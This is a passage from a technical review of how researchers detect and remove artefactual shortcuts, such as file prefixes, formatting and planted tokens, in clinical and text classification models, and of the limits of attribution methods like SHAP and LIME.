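The way tokens are removed can also reverse a test's result. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the highest-scoring 20% of a text's tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They then counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For one small Llama model that judges whether one sentence implies another, the tokens with the highest attention scores beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. The result for a Qwen model on the same task is more convincing, because both methods gave about 77%.

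Basu and Chakraborty compared top-ranked tokens with random ones in deletion tests. The top-ranked tokens did worse in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method. The study used film reviews, news and sentence pairs, so its figures may not apply to clinical notes, but deletion tests there would also need a random baseline to show whether top-ranked tokens matter more than others.

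Masking one file prefix disturbs a record far less than masking half its words, but if a model was trained only on records with a prefix, its prediction may still change because the prefix is missing. Swapping the prefix for another ordinary value avoids this problem.

### Swapping the patient's stated gender

In a swap test, a researcher changes one detail, keeps the clinical content fixed and compares the model's two answers. In October 2026, Sakib and colleagues reported such a test on hospital discharge summaries that experts had labelled for 16 diseases. They asked the Llama model whether each patient had a given disease, with the sentence "The patient is a [gender]" in the instructions, filled in once as male and once as female. The note itself stayed the same.

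| Disease | Notes | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| hypertension | 531 | 53.5% |
| heart failure | 243 | 37.9% |
| diabetes | 572 | 35.1% |
| depression | 582 | 29.6% |
| asthma | 572 | 14.0% |
| gout | 598 | 9.7% |

These are the highest and lowest of the 16 rates, along with four others. Overall, about a quarter of the answers changed. When an answer changed, at least one of the two versions must be wrong, since the note either supports the diagnosis or doesn't. The model probably wasn't just applying medical knowledge about sex and disease, because gout is considerably more common in men yet had the lowest rate.

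The test probably exaggerates how much gender matters. Discharge summaries usually mention the patient's sex, so one of the two prompts will normally contradict the note, and the model may be reacting to the contradiction. The model could also answer "Questionable", so some of the changes may be to that answer rather than between yes and no. Sakib and colleagues don't compare the swap with an equally small but meaningless edit. When they reworded the whole prompt, the overall rate fell from 25.1% to 21.2%, so the result depends somewhat on the phrasing. Their correction method, which adjusts an answer according to how the model's preference develops from layer to layer, reduced the overall rate from 25.1% to 21.5%.

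The same procedure works for format tokens, although gender is an attribute of the patient rather than an artefact. A researcher could replace IC- with another desk's prefix, STROKE SCALE with a neutral heading, or the three underscores of MIMIC-IV with the bracketed marks of MIMIC-III. A new prefix is unlikely to contradict the rest of the note, whereas a changed gender can. The researcher must still change every copy of the token, and headings need more care than prefixes because a heading can affect the meaning of the text beneath it.

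Researchers can also swap several details at once. *Robust or Suggestible?* varies the education, insurance, marital status, language and other social details of invented patients to test whether these details affect a model's predictions about drug side effects.

### Spacing, typing errors and style in patient messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested changes in format and style. It used 61 invented messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on sex. Four language models, including GPT-4, answered each message. The researchers then determined whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

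Language models can give different answers to the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the unchanged messages and measured how often the advice still changed. The table gives the increase over that rate, in percentage points. The last column gives the increase in cases where a model wrongly switched to recommending home care, judged against clinicians' answers.

| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Advice to see a clinician changed | Home care wrongly recommended |
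|---|---|---|---|
| extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| all lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| all capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| uncertain wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The changes in wording had the largest effects on home-care advice, but they are the hardest to interpret. A language model rewrote these messages, adding phrases such as "good heavens" or "I suppose". A patient who sounds less sure of a symptom has arguably given the doctor different information. Changing the case of the letters does not change the information, so its effects are better evidence that models respond to format.

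The spacing test is slightly harder to interpret. The researchers inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at a random 1.5% of positions in the text, so many must have landed inside words and some may have split the name of a drug or symptom. In a separate experiment with 1,333 diagnostic cases, the same kind of edit lowered the models' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on written cases and by 9.1 in multi-turn conversations. The spacing also had an uneven effect, with about 7% more errors in treatment advice for female patients than for male patients.

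As with the duplicated paragraphs in hospital notes, a model's sensitivity to an edit doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut. Nobody has shown that extra spaces predict any outcome in the training data. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that answers change, not that a particular edit always moves them in the same direction.

### Shuffling a field across patients

Shuffling suits administrative fields such as a file prefix, ward code or admission type. A researcher randomly reassigns one field's values among the test patients, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the drop in performance over several shuffles. Unlike masking, shuffling leaves no gaps and keeps each value as common as before. In the two-feature model, accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, as it would at a hospital where the prefix is uninformative.

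If the records are serialised as text, the researcher has to shuffle the field before writing them out and change any copies in the notes, or the model can recover the original value. Shuffling can also produce impossible records, such as a man with a file from the maternity ward, and the model's response to these may inflate the drop in performance.

A less obvious mistake is to shuffle values only among patients with the same outcome. In the two-feature model, 95% of the sick patients would still have the prefix associated with disease, and accuracy would stay at 95%, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the prefix. A large drop in accuracy after a proper shuffle shows only that the model uses the field, not that the field is a shortcut, because shuffling potassium results would lower the accuracy of a good model too.

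### Training on artefacts alone, and without them

Another test is to train a new model on only the suspected artefacts, such as headings, separators, placeholders and the length of the record, and test it on held-out records. If it scores nearly as well as a model trained on the full records, a high score on this dataset is no evidence of medical understanding. The model trained only on the interviewer's prompts in DAIC-WOZ is an example.

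This test can show that the full model could use the artefacts, but not that it does. A poor score is also inconclusive, because an artefact may be informative only in combination with the clinical text. A useful control is to retrain the artefact-only model on shuffled labels, which should bring its score down to chance. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used this control when they trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from DAPF's internal activations. Its F1 score was 0.80 with the real labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones, so it had not just memorised arbitrary labels.

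In the opposite test, the researcher removes the artefact from the training and test records, retrains the model with the same settings and compares the scores. A drop at the original hospital means the artefact supplied predictive information that the rest of the record did not. As in the two-feature example, the new model may still be the better one to use elsewhere.

The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the artefact may survive in another form, as the trace of the deleted diagnoses apparently did in the INFORMS contest. Retraining also produces a different model, so the result doesn't prove what the original one relied on. A small drop may be due to chance. In the dementia study, the standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was as high as 2.4 percentage points, so a two-point drop after a single retraining would be very weak evidence that the model depended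 on the token.

### Testing at another site

Testing the finished model on another hospital's records is the most direct check of whether its performance carries over. But performance can drop for reasons other than a shortcut, and two hospitals that use the same templates may share the artefact.

This test gives a much clearer answer when combined with masking. Masking the prefix lowers the two-feature model's accuracy from 95% to 80% at the original hospital, but raises it from 50% to 80% at the hospital where the prefix is uninformative. This improvement would be hard to explain by a different mix of patients or a different laboratory, although either could explain the model's poor performance there before masking.

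### G-AUDIT and the dataset itself

All of these tests require a trained model. G-AUDIT, the 2025 method behind the audits by Drenkow and colleagues, examines the dataset beforehand and ranks its attributes by two measures, *utility* and *detectability*. Leaving aside a correction for chance, they are

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

detectability = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *Â*)

where *Y* is the label, *A* is an attribute and *Â* is a program's guess at the attribute from the input. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Utility is therefore the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, and detectability is the amount by which the program's guess reduces uncertainty about the attribute. An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both.

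In the two-feature example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The prefix has a utility of 0.71 bits and the finding 0.28. When the prefix is in the input, its detectability is 1 bit, the maximum. If a developer deletes the prefix but a program can still guess it correctly 90% of the time from the note's template, its detectability is 0.53 bits, which shows that deleting the field was not enough.

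However, the program might guess the prefix by recognising the disease, because the two are correlated. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate programs on sick and healthy patients when the disease affects the record, so that the diagnosis can't help predict the prefix. They omit this step when the record determines the label, as when an annotator labels a passage, because separating the records by label could create a false association.

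Researchers applied G-AUDIT to 5,201 passages from medical notes, each consisting of a potentially stigmatising word or phrase and the ten words on either side. In the tasks on patients' compliance and appearance, clinical specialty was more closely tied to the label than race or sex was. In the third task, on language that questioned patients' credibility, all three attributes had low utility, but sex was the most detectable attribute in any of the tasks. A model could therefore recover something about the patient's sex from those passages, but using it would do little to help predict the label. This fits an earlier study of models trained on the same data, in which researchers could recover only one demographic attribute at above-baseline levels, which was sex in the credibility task.

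The most detectable attributes in the intensive care table included ventilator use, the markers of missing values, and the drugs dopamine, norepinephrine and vasopressin, which doctors give to raise dangerously low blood pressure. To check the measure, Drenkow and colleagues trained a transformer to predict death and tested how easily they could recover each attribute from its internal representation. The attributes that G-AUDIT rated as detectable were generally easy to recover from the transformer, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the type of program used to guess the attributes.

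G-AUDIT includes an optional experiment with a planted shortcut to estimate how badly a model might fail, which utility in bits doesn't measure. The researchers add an artificial attribute that is easy to detect, such as an extra token in a text or an extra column in a table, and vary how often it agrees with the label. For each level of agreement, they train a model and test it on two sets of records, one where the attribute agrees with the label as often as in training and one where it always points to the wrong label. They then estimate the drop in AUROC for each real attribute by looking up the drop between the two tests at the same utility. The estimated drop was as much as 0.2 for some attributes in the intensive care table.

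That figure is a rough upper limit, since few hospitals would reverse a pattern completely and real attributes are often harder to detect than a planted token. Doctors using G-AUDIT must still decide whether an attribute such as norepinephrine is a shortcut or legitimate evidence that the patient is in shock. G-AUDIT can rate only attributes that somebody has listed. If one clinic's template puts two spaces after every colon and nobody has recorded which notes came from that template, G-AUDIT has no attribute to test.

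## Artefacts that attribution misses

To measure how often attribution misses an artefact, researchers need a model whose shortcuts they already know. They usually create one by adding an artefact (a *planted shortcut*) to the training data and confirming that the model has learned to use it. They then check whether the attribution scores single it out.

### Planted tokens in film reviews and comments

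In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label: #0 for one class and #1 for the other. In a harder version, #0 and #1 determine the label only if the text also contains another special token. In another version, every text contains both #0 and #1, and the label depends on which comes first. Real shortcuts can also depend on order, since "3 out of 10" indicates a negative review only if the words are in that order.

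For each shortcut, they trained one model on the original texts and another on a mixture that included texts with the planted tokens. They then tested both on texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. The models trained on the original texts were right 50% of the time. Those trained on the mixture were right at least 99.7% of the time, so they must have learned the shortcut, and a faithful attribution method should rank the planted tokens at the top.

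The table shows how often the top-ranked tokens for the language model BERT were the planted ones, averaged over the three datasets. The results for LIME and integrated gradients come from settings that were among the best.

| Method | Single token | Token plus context token | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| length of the gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% |
| integrated gradients | 80% | 57% | 60% |
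| gradient times input | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| average of the gradient | 41% | 42% | 42% |

The top and bottom rows use the same gradients. Each token's gradient is a list of numbers. Taking its length as a vector found nearly every planted token, while averaging its entries missed more than half, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think the choice between length and average explains some of the poor results that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported for gradients. However, using the length loses the sign.

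The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT but not for an LSTM, a recurrent network. In the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, the same score as a method that always found one and missed the other. In the toxic comments, a reader would have had to go down its ranking to the 26th token on average to see both tokens of the context shortcut. Gradient times input, which did badly on BERT, found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM.

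All these figures come from one training run per model. The test was also fairly easy, because the planted tokens occurred nowhere in the original texts and the shortcut was always right. A heading that is also an ordinary medical word would be harder to find.

### Tags and blur in X-rays

An auditor usually doesn't know which artefact to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class once the artefact was added, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

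They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. A similarity of 1 means that the two are identical, and scores above about 0.5 indicate moderate similarity. These are the results for the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays: faulty model | Hand X-rays: normal model | Dogs: faulty model | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
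| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as clearly when the model ignored it. For the dogs, there was almost no difference. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, unless the same method leaves the tag unmarked in a model known to ignore it. *Feature salience* (2026) offers an explanation in its full title, that the salience of a feature, not its value for the task, drives explanations. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

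In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. With heatmaps, the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious signals. It fell to 2 only for participants who had been warned and who used a method that tests for named concepts, such as the tag. The heatmaps made people more hesitant, but a rating of 3 would not keep a faulty clinical model out of a hospital. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know what to look for.

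### Tracing a shortcut to attention heads

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) examine how a shortcut operates inside a language model. They trained GPT-2 to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training excerpts, they inserted the name of an actor who appeared only in positive reviews or of one who appeared only in negative reviews.

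Putting the "bad" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. With names in 1% of the training excerpts, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the excerpts and indicated the correct label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points. A template quirk in a few dozen clinical notes could therefore affect a model's predictions.

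To locate the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review containing the shortcut name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length. They copied the activity of one component at a time from the random-name run into the shortcut run and measured how much the model's preference for one label changed. Most of the effect came from a few late-layer attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Early layers retrieve information associated with the name, and these heads carry it to the position where the model makes its prediction. When the researchers copied only this pathway's activity into reviews with random names, it reproduced more than half of the shortcut's effect on accuracy.

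*Head-based token attribution* uses this finding to score tokens:

score of token *i* = sum over selected heads of (attention to *i*) × (how strongly the information taken from *i* favours one label over the other)

The method selects the heads whose output most strongly favours a label. The second factor supplies the direction that an attention weight lacks. The method needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME in the same study. It distinguished shortcut names from random names about as well as LIME and better than integrated gradients. Its scores for the two kinds of name were further apart than LIME's, which makes it easier to choose an alarm threshold.

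However, Eshuijs and colleagues checked only the names' scores, so their test doesn't show whether someone who knew nothing about the actors would have noticed the names. The score can also end up on a later token than the artefact. For the rating "4/10", the method scored "10" higher than "4", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't interpret the rating before its last token. Similarly, the score for a file number such as IC-20417 might fall on its last digits. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that if a model combines the whole text before making a prediction, the final full stop could get the highest score.

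### A planted site label and a hospital marker

Hasić, Wang and colleagues tested attribution on models that read both an image and a text in *Which Modality Decides?* (August 2026). One dataset paired handwritten digits with short text records, and in 2% of cases a line beginning "Site:" revealed the digit. The other contained 2,182 chest X-ray studies with their reports, and a hospital marker in the image identified 6% of the studies as abnormal. The researchers kept only the test cases in which the model followed the shortcut even though the other evidence contradicted it.

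| Method | Overlap with the "Site:" line | AUROC for detecting shortcut use in X-ray studies |
|---|---|---|
| gradient times input | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| MM-SHAP (SHAP for images with text) | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| counterfactual method | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hasić and colleagues developed the counterfactual method. It searches for small, realistic edits to the image and the text that change the prediction, then calculates how much of the change is due to each. A reviewer can inspect the edit, such as a deleted marker that turns "abnormal" into "normal". An existing method that looks for the parts of the input necessary and sufficient for a prediction did almost as well, with scores of 1.00 and 0.995.

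The counterfactual method edits text one line at a time and the planted artefact was exactly one line, which makes the perfect overlap less impressive. The X-ray test had at most ten studies in each group. Its marker was in the image, so the results may not apply to artefacts in clinical notes.

Hasić and colleagues detect shortcuts by looking for predictions that depend on the image or the text to an unusual degree for that model. This worked for a marker that appeared in 6% of studies. They acknowledge that a shortcut affecting most records would look normal. This could include a file prefix, which is on every record. The search also takes 45 to 71 seconds per record, so it suits an occasional audit better than routine use.

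### Repeated tokens

Some failures result from how the methods calculate their scores. Suppose that, for the model with a file prefix and a clinical finding, an export program prints the prefix on each of three pages. Training might spread the prefix's weight of 2.944 evenly over the three copies, so that each scores 2.944 / 3 = 0.981. If the patient also has the finding, which scores 1.386, the finding ranks first. The model then appears to rely mainly on clinical information, although the three copies together have more than twice the influence of the finding.

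The model's output could also depend only on whether the prefix appears at least once. The output is then *saturated*, and removing one of the three copies doesn't change it because two are left. Occlusion therefore gives every copy a score of zero, even though the prefix still adds 2.944 to the log-odds.

| Method | Each copy, if the effects add up | Each copy, if one is enough | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
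| Occlusion | 0.981 | 0 | 1.386 |
| LIME | 0.981 | 0.736 | 1.386 |
| Shapley values | 0.981 | 0.981 | 1.386 |

The figures for LIME are based on hiding each token half the time and weighting all the altered copies equally. With LIME's usual weights, its scores in the middle column would be closer to zero, which is occlusion's score. None of the methods ranks the prefix above the finding in either case.

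An analyst can solve this for exact copies of a token by adding up their Shapley values or hiding them all at once. It is harder when different words carry the same information. A file from intensive care might contain the prefix IC-, the heading FLOWSHEET and a standard sentence about visiting hours, each of which identifies the ward. Software can't group these by spelling, and testing every possible group of three tokens in a 1,000-token record would take about 166 million model runs.

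Correlated features also make rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose, as in their proof, that two features are near-duplicates. Training with one random seed may produce a model that relies more on the first feature, and training with another may produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A ranking that puts the two features in the same order both times must then be wrong about one of the models.

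In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. An artefact that closely tracks a clinical finding could therefore rank first in one audit and below the finding in the next. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores across at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-duplicates as tied. The average is a stable measure of what the training procedure tends to produce, but a hospital uses a single model, which may rely mostly on the artefact.

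### Artefacts without a token of their own

Attribution methods score individual tokens, but an artefact can be a property of the whole record, such as the length of a note. Suppose that sicker patients have longer notes, and a model has learned to add 0.002 to the log-odds of death for every token. Length alone then adds 4.0 for a note of 2,000 tokens, but each token scores only 0.002, so the effect would not appear in a list of top tokens. An analyst could notice it by adding up the scores outside the top 20 and comparing the total with the length of the note.

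The order of the fields in a record may reveal its source. If one hospital's software lists allergies before medications and another's lists them after, their records can contain the same words and differ only in order. An attribution method might give "allergies" a high score because hiding the word disrupts this pattern, but a reader would see a medical heading and not think of its position.

Truncation can also reveal a document's length. If discharge summaries usually end with the same standard instructions, a model that reads only the beginning, like that of Miok and colleagues, could recognise a long summary because those instructions are absent. Token attribution can't score the missing instructions because they have no tokens in the input.

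Missing entries have the same problem if the software leaves out empty fields. A record with no temperature line has no token for the missing value, so attribution methods can't score it. Writing out every gap in the same way, for example as "Temperature: missing", gives them a token to score.

The blurred backgrounds that heatmaps failed to reveal in Adebayo and colleagues' study are a comparable case in images. For this reason, Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of specific tokens. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

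Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for such artefacts without using token scores. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as a high word count or many words shared between two sentences. It writes each pattern as a short rule that a computer can check on any text. The researchers keep the rules that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then check whether the classifier relies on a rule in two steps:

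1. They take texts in which the pattern points to the wrong label, and test whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
2. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the probability of that label falls.

They applied this method to classifiers that predict whether one sentence implies another, and it detected two known shortcuts, shared words and negation. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in the data, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on only six. A pattern's presence in the data therefore doesn't prove that a particular model uses it.

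Ravuru and Srivastava did not test clinical notes, but an auditor could write similar rules for clinical notes, such as "the note has more than 1,500 words" or "allergies come before medications". The search covers only patterns that the language model suggests. Some edits would also be difficult, because shortening a note without removing any information about the patient is much harder than deleting "never" from a sentence.

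### Tokens that correct other tokens

Attribution can also give a high score to a token that has no association with the disease. Suppose that half of a hospital's thermometers read one degree too high, that nurses pick them up at random, and that each record names the device. Half of the patients have an infection and a true temperature of 38.5, and the other half have no infection and a true temperature of 37.5. A reading of 38.5 could then belong to an infected patient with an accurate thermometer or a healthy patient with a faulty one. A model that receives only the reading is right 75% of the time. If it also receives the device code, it can correct the error and is always right:

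output = reading − (1 if the thermometer is faulty) − 38

The model predicts infection when the output is positive. For an infected patient with an accurate thermometer, the output is 0.5. SHAP compares each value with its average over all patients. The patient's reading equals the average of 38.5, so it scores 0. The faulty-device indicator is 0 and averages 0.5, so it scores −1 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.5. SHAP therefore attributes the whole prediction to the faulty-device indicator, although infection is equally common with both kinds of thermometer.

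Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*, because it suppresses noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that even the weights of a simple linear model can be misleading in this way. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to common explanation methods. In its model, one feature contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. The paper derives formulas showing that gradients, deletion tests, shuffling and partial dependence plots (which chart the average output for each value of a feature) all assign importance to the second feature.

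Haufe and colleagues proposed an alternative that avoids this by measuring how each feature covaries with the model's output. In the thermometer example, it would give the device code a score of zero, because the corrected output is the same on average for both devices.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods that assign importance to suppressors can't distinguish them from confounders, which are associated with both the label and other features. An auditor who finds a high score on a device code therefore can't tell whether sicker patients tend to get that device or whether the model is using the code to correct the device's readings.

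It is debatable whether the score is an error. Wilming and colleagues treat it as one because they define important features as those associated with the label. But the model does use the device code. Shuffling the codes across patients would lower its accuracy from 100% to 75%, and it would start making mistakes if the hospital repaired its thermometers. The score would therefore be useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model depends on. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the code predicts infection, and can check this by comparing infection rates between the devices.

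That check isn't a complete solution. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that looking at each feature separately isn't enough, and argues that importance scores need causal information.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the proof mentioned earlier that integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at identifying spurious features. The proof applies to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

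To see the problem, suppose a model's only input is the patient's potassium, which is 4.0, and the baseline is 3.0. Completeness requires the attribution score to equal the risk at 4.0 minus the risk at 3.0.

| | Risk at 3.0 | Risk at 4.0 | Score | Shape of the curve between 3.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | +40 points | flat |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 0 | rising steeply |

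Model A has the higher score, but a small change in this patient's potassium would not affect its prediction. Model B has a score of zero, but the same change would greatly affect its prediction. The score compares two distant points and contains no information about how the prediction changes near the patient.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen. For any behaviour near the patient and any score, some model has both, so analysts can't infer the behaviour from the score alone. In the worst case, a test based on the score detects a real dependence no more often than it raises a false alarm.

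The theorem rests on two main assumptions. First, the input can vary over a range around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the analyst is asking about. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient's value with straight-line segments elsewhere, as is true of ordinary neural networks. An analyst who knows more about the data or the training may be able to do better.

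These assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to artefactual tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to inputs that take a limited number of values, provided there are more than a few. A file prefix that is either present or absent takes only two values. If it is the model's only input and the baseline lacks it, its score equals the effect of removing it, which is what an auditor wants to know. When many tokens interact, the score is harder to interpret.

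A worst-case result also doesn't show how often attribution fails on models that people train in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three sets of images, and tested whether the attribution scores identified the inputs the networks were sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images.

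Several things remain possible. All of these methods work for linear models, including the two-feature model when it explains log-odds. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. An analyst can also change an input many times and run the model again. For a single input, the chance of detecting a dependence is at least

1 − (1 − 2*ε* / (*L* × *δ*))^*n*

where *n* is the number of runs, *δ* is the largest change to the input, *ε* is the smallest effect worth detecting and *L* is the model's maximum slope. With a change of 0.05, an effect of 0.01 and a maximum slope of 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when the analyst has to vary several inputs together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance of more than 90%.

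These results concern models that developers train in good faith, but developers can also deliberately build a model that gives misleading explanations.

### The case for attribution

Despite these results, attribution is still defensible as a first check, because it works well for a single visible artefact that a reader can recognise. In BERT, both LIME and the length of the gradient found a planted token 99% of the time, and crowd workers needed only minutes to pick out the message headers that the newsgroup classifier relied on. A prefix such as IC- that occurs once in each record is similar.

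Adebayo and colleagues agree that heatmaps can confirm a model's reliance on a visible signal if the analyst already suspects it. The analyst has to use an input that contains the signal and explain the class that the signal points to. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown. Adebayo and colleagues' own experiment offers weak evidence for this. Among participants who had received no warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating of the faulty model to 3, while the normal model's rating stayed at 4.

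Attribution also takes little compute. With gradient methods or head-based token attribution, an auditor can score thousands of records without retraining the model. This makes attribution worth running even if it finds only the obvious artefacts, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the model has no shortcuts.

The planted-shortcut experiments suggest a way to judge how much it means when an attribution method finds no shortcut. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the type of shortcut one wants to find in a copy of the training data and checking which methods detect it. A hospital could add a false file prefix to a copy of its own notes, once as a single token and once as three copies. If a method misses the false prefix, its failure to highlight a real one is very little evidence that the model ignores prefixes. Detecting the false prefix would give the hospital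 some reason to trust the method for prefixes, but not for note length or field order.

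## Removing an artefact from the data or the model

Once tests have shown that a model depends on an artefact, its developers can delete the artefact from the records, mask it during training or suppress it inside the model. As in the two-feature example, removing a real shortcut should lower the model's score at the hospital where it was trained and raise it at others. None of the main studies of these three remedies tested its models at a second hospital, so their results are better evidence of the drawbacks of removal than of its benefits.

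### Keeping only the medical content

The most drastic way to clean a note is to keep the medical terms and discard almost everything else. *Less is More* (Douglas, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that assign billing codes to MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. One language model finds mentions of disorders, findings, procedures, drugs and background facts such as allergies. A second classifies each mention as present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about someone else, such as a relative. Software then drops the absent and hypothetical mentions and all normal findings, and lists the rest in their original order under standardised headings.

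| | Full summaries | Medical mentions only |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 1,627 words | 353 words |
| Micro F1 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| Macro F1 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Training time | 28.8 hours | 10.9 hours |

Micro F1 pools the decisions about all codes, so common codes dominate it. Macro F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. With the shorter notes, both scores fell by about one point and training time fell by more than half, not counting the time the software takes to find the mentions, which it does only once per note. Douglas and colleagues trained each model once, so they can't say how much of the drop would persist in a second run.

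They wanted faster training and clearer explanations, and didn't test whether the full-text model used any shortcuts. Their method would delete separators, underscores and boilerplate, but it keeps the headings, the order of the mentions and, indirectly, the length of the note, all of which can reveal a template. When they shuffled the mentions and headings, micro F1 fell by 1.5 points and macro F1 by 3.0. They attribute the drop to lost context, which is plausible because a shuffled diagnosis may end up under the wrong heading. The order of the sections itself could also have been informative.

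The cleaning rules suit billing, where nobody codes a normal finding. A model that predicts death would lose useful evidence if the rules removed the finding that a patient's lungs were clear. Restricting the retained mentions to two categories, disorders and procedures, lowered micro F1 by 6.7 points. The method would also keep medical terms such as "palliative care" even if they were recorded after the model was supposed to make its prediction.

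### Masking the words that attribution flags

Developers who know which words cause the trouble can leave the rest of the note alone. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine described a method that uses attribution to choose the words, AuditBERT-Discharge, in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*. Their model predicts whether a patient will go home the day after elective spine surgery. The data cover 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which ended the next day. The method has four steps:

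1. Train BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to clinical text, on the original notes.
2. Calculate SHAP scores for the tokens in the training notes and average their absolute values.
3. Mask every word that has one of the highest averages and is also on a prepared list of discharge terms.
4. Train an otherwise identical model on the masked notes, and test both models on unmasked ones.

"Discharge", "dc" and phrases about going home soon were among the highest-scoring tokens, even though the researchers had already filtered the notes by timestamp.

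| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Next-day discharges that the model found | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It improves with better ranking and better *calibration*, which means that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Since the ranking got slightly worse, the improvement must come from calibration.

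Better calibration is weak evidence that a shortcut is gone, because developers can improve calibration without removing the shortcut. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, a companion paper by the same group on the same patients, rescaling the outputs of a logistic regression improved its Brier score from 0.19 to 0.14, while its AUROC hardly moved (0.78 to 0.79).

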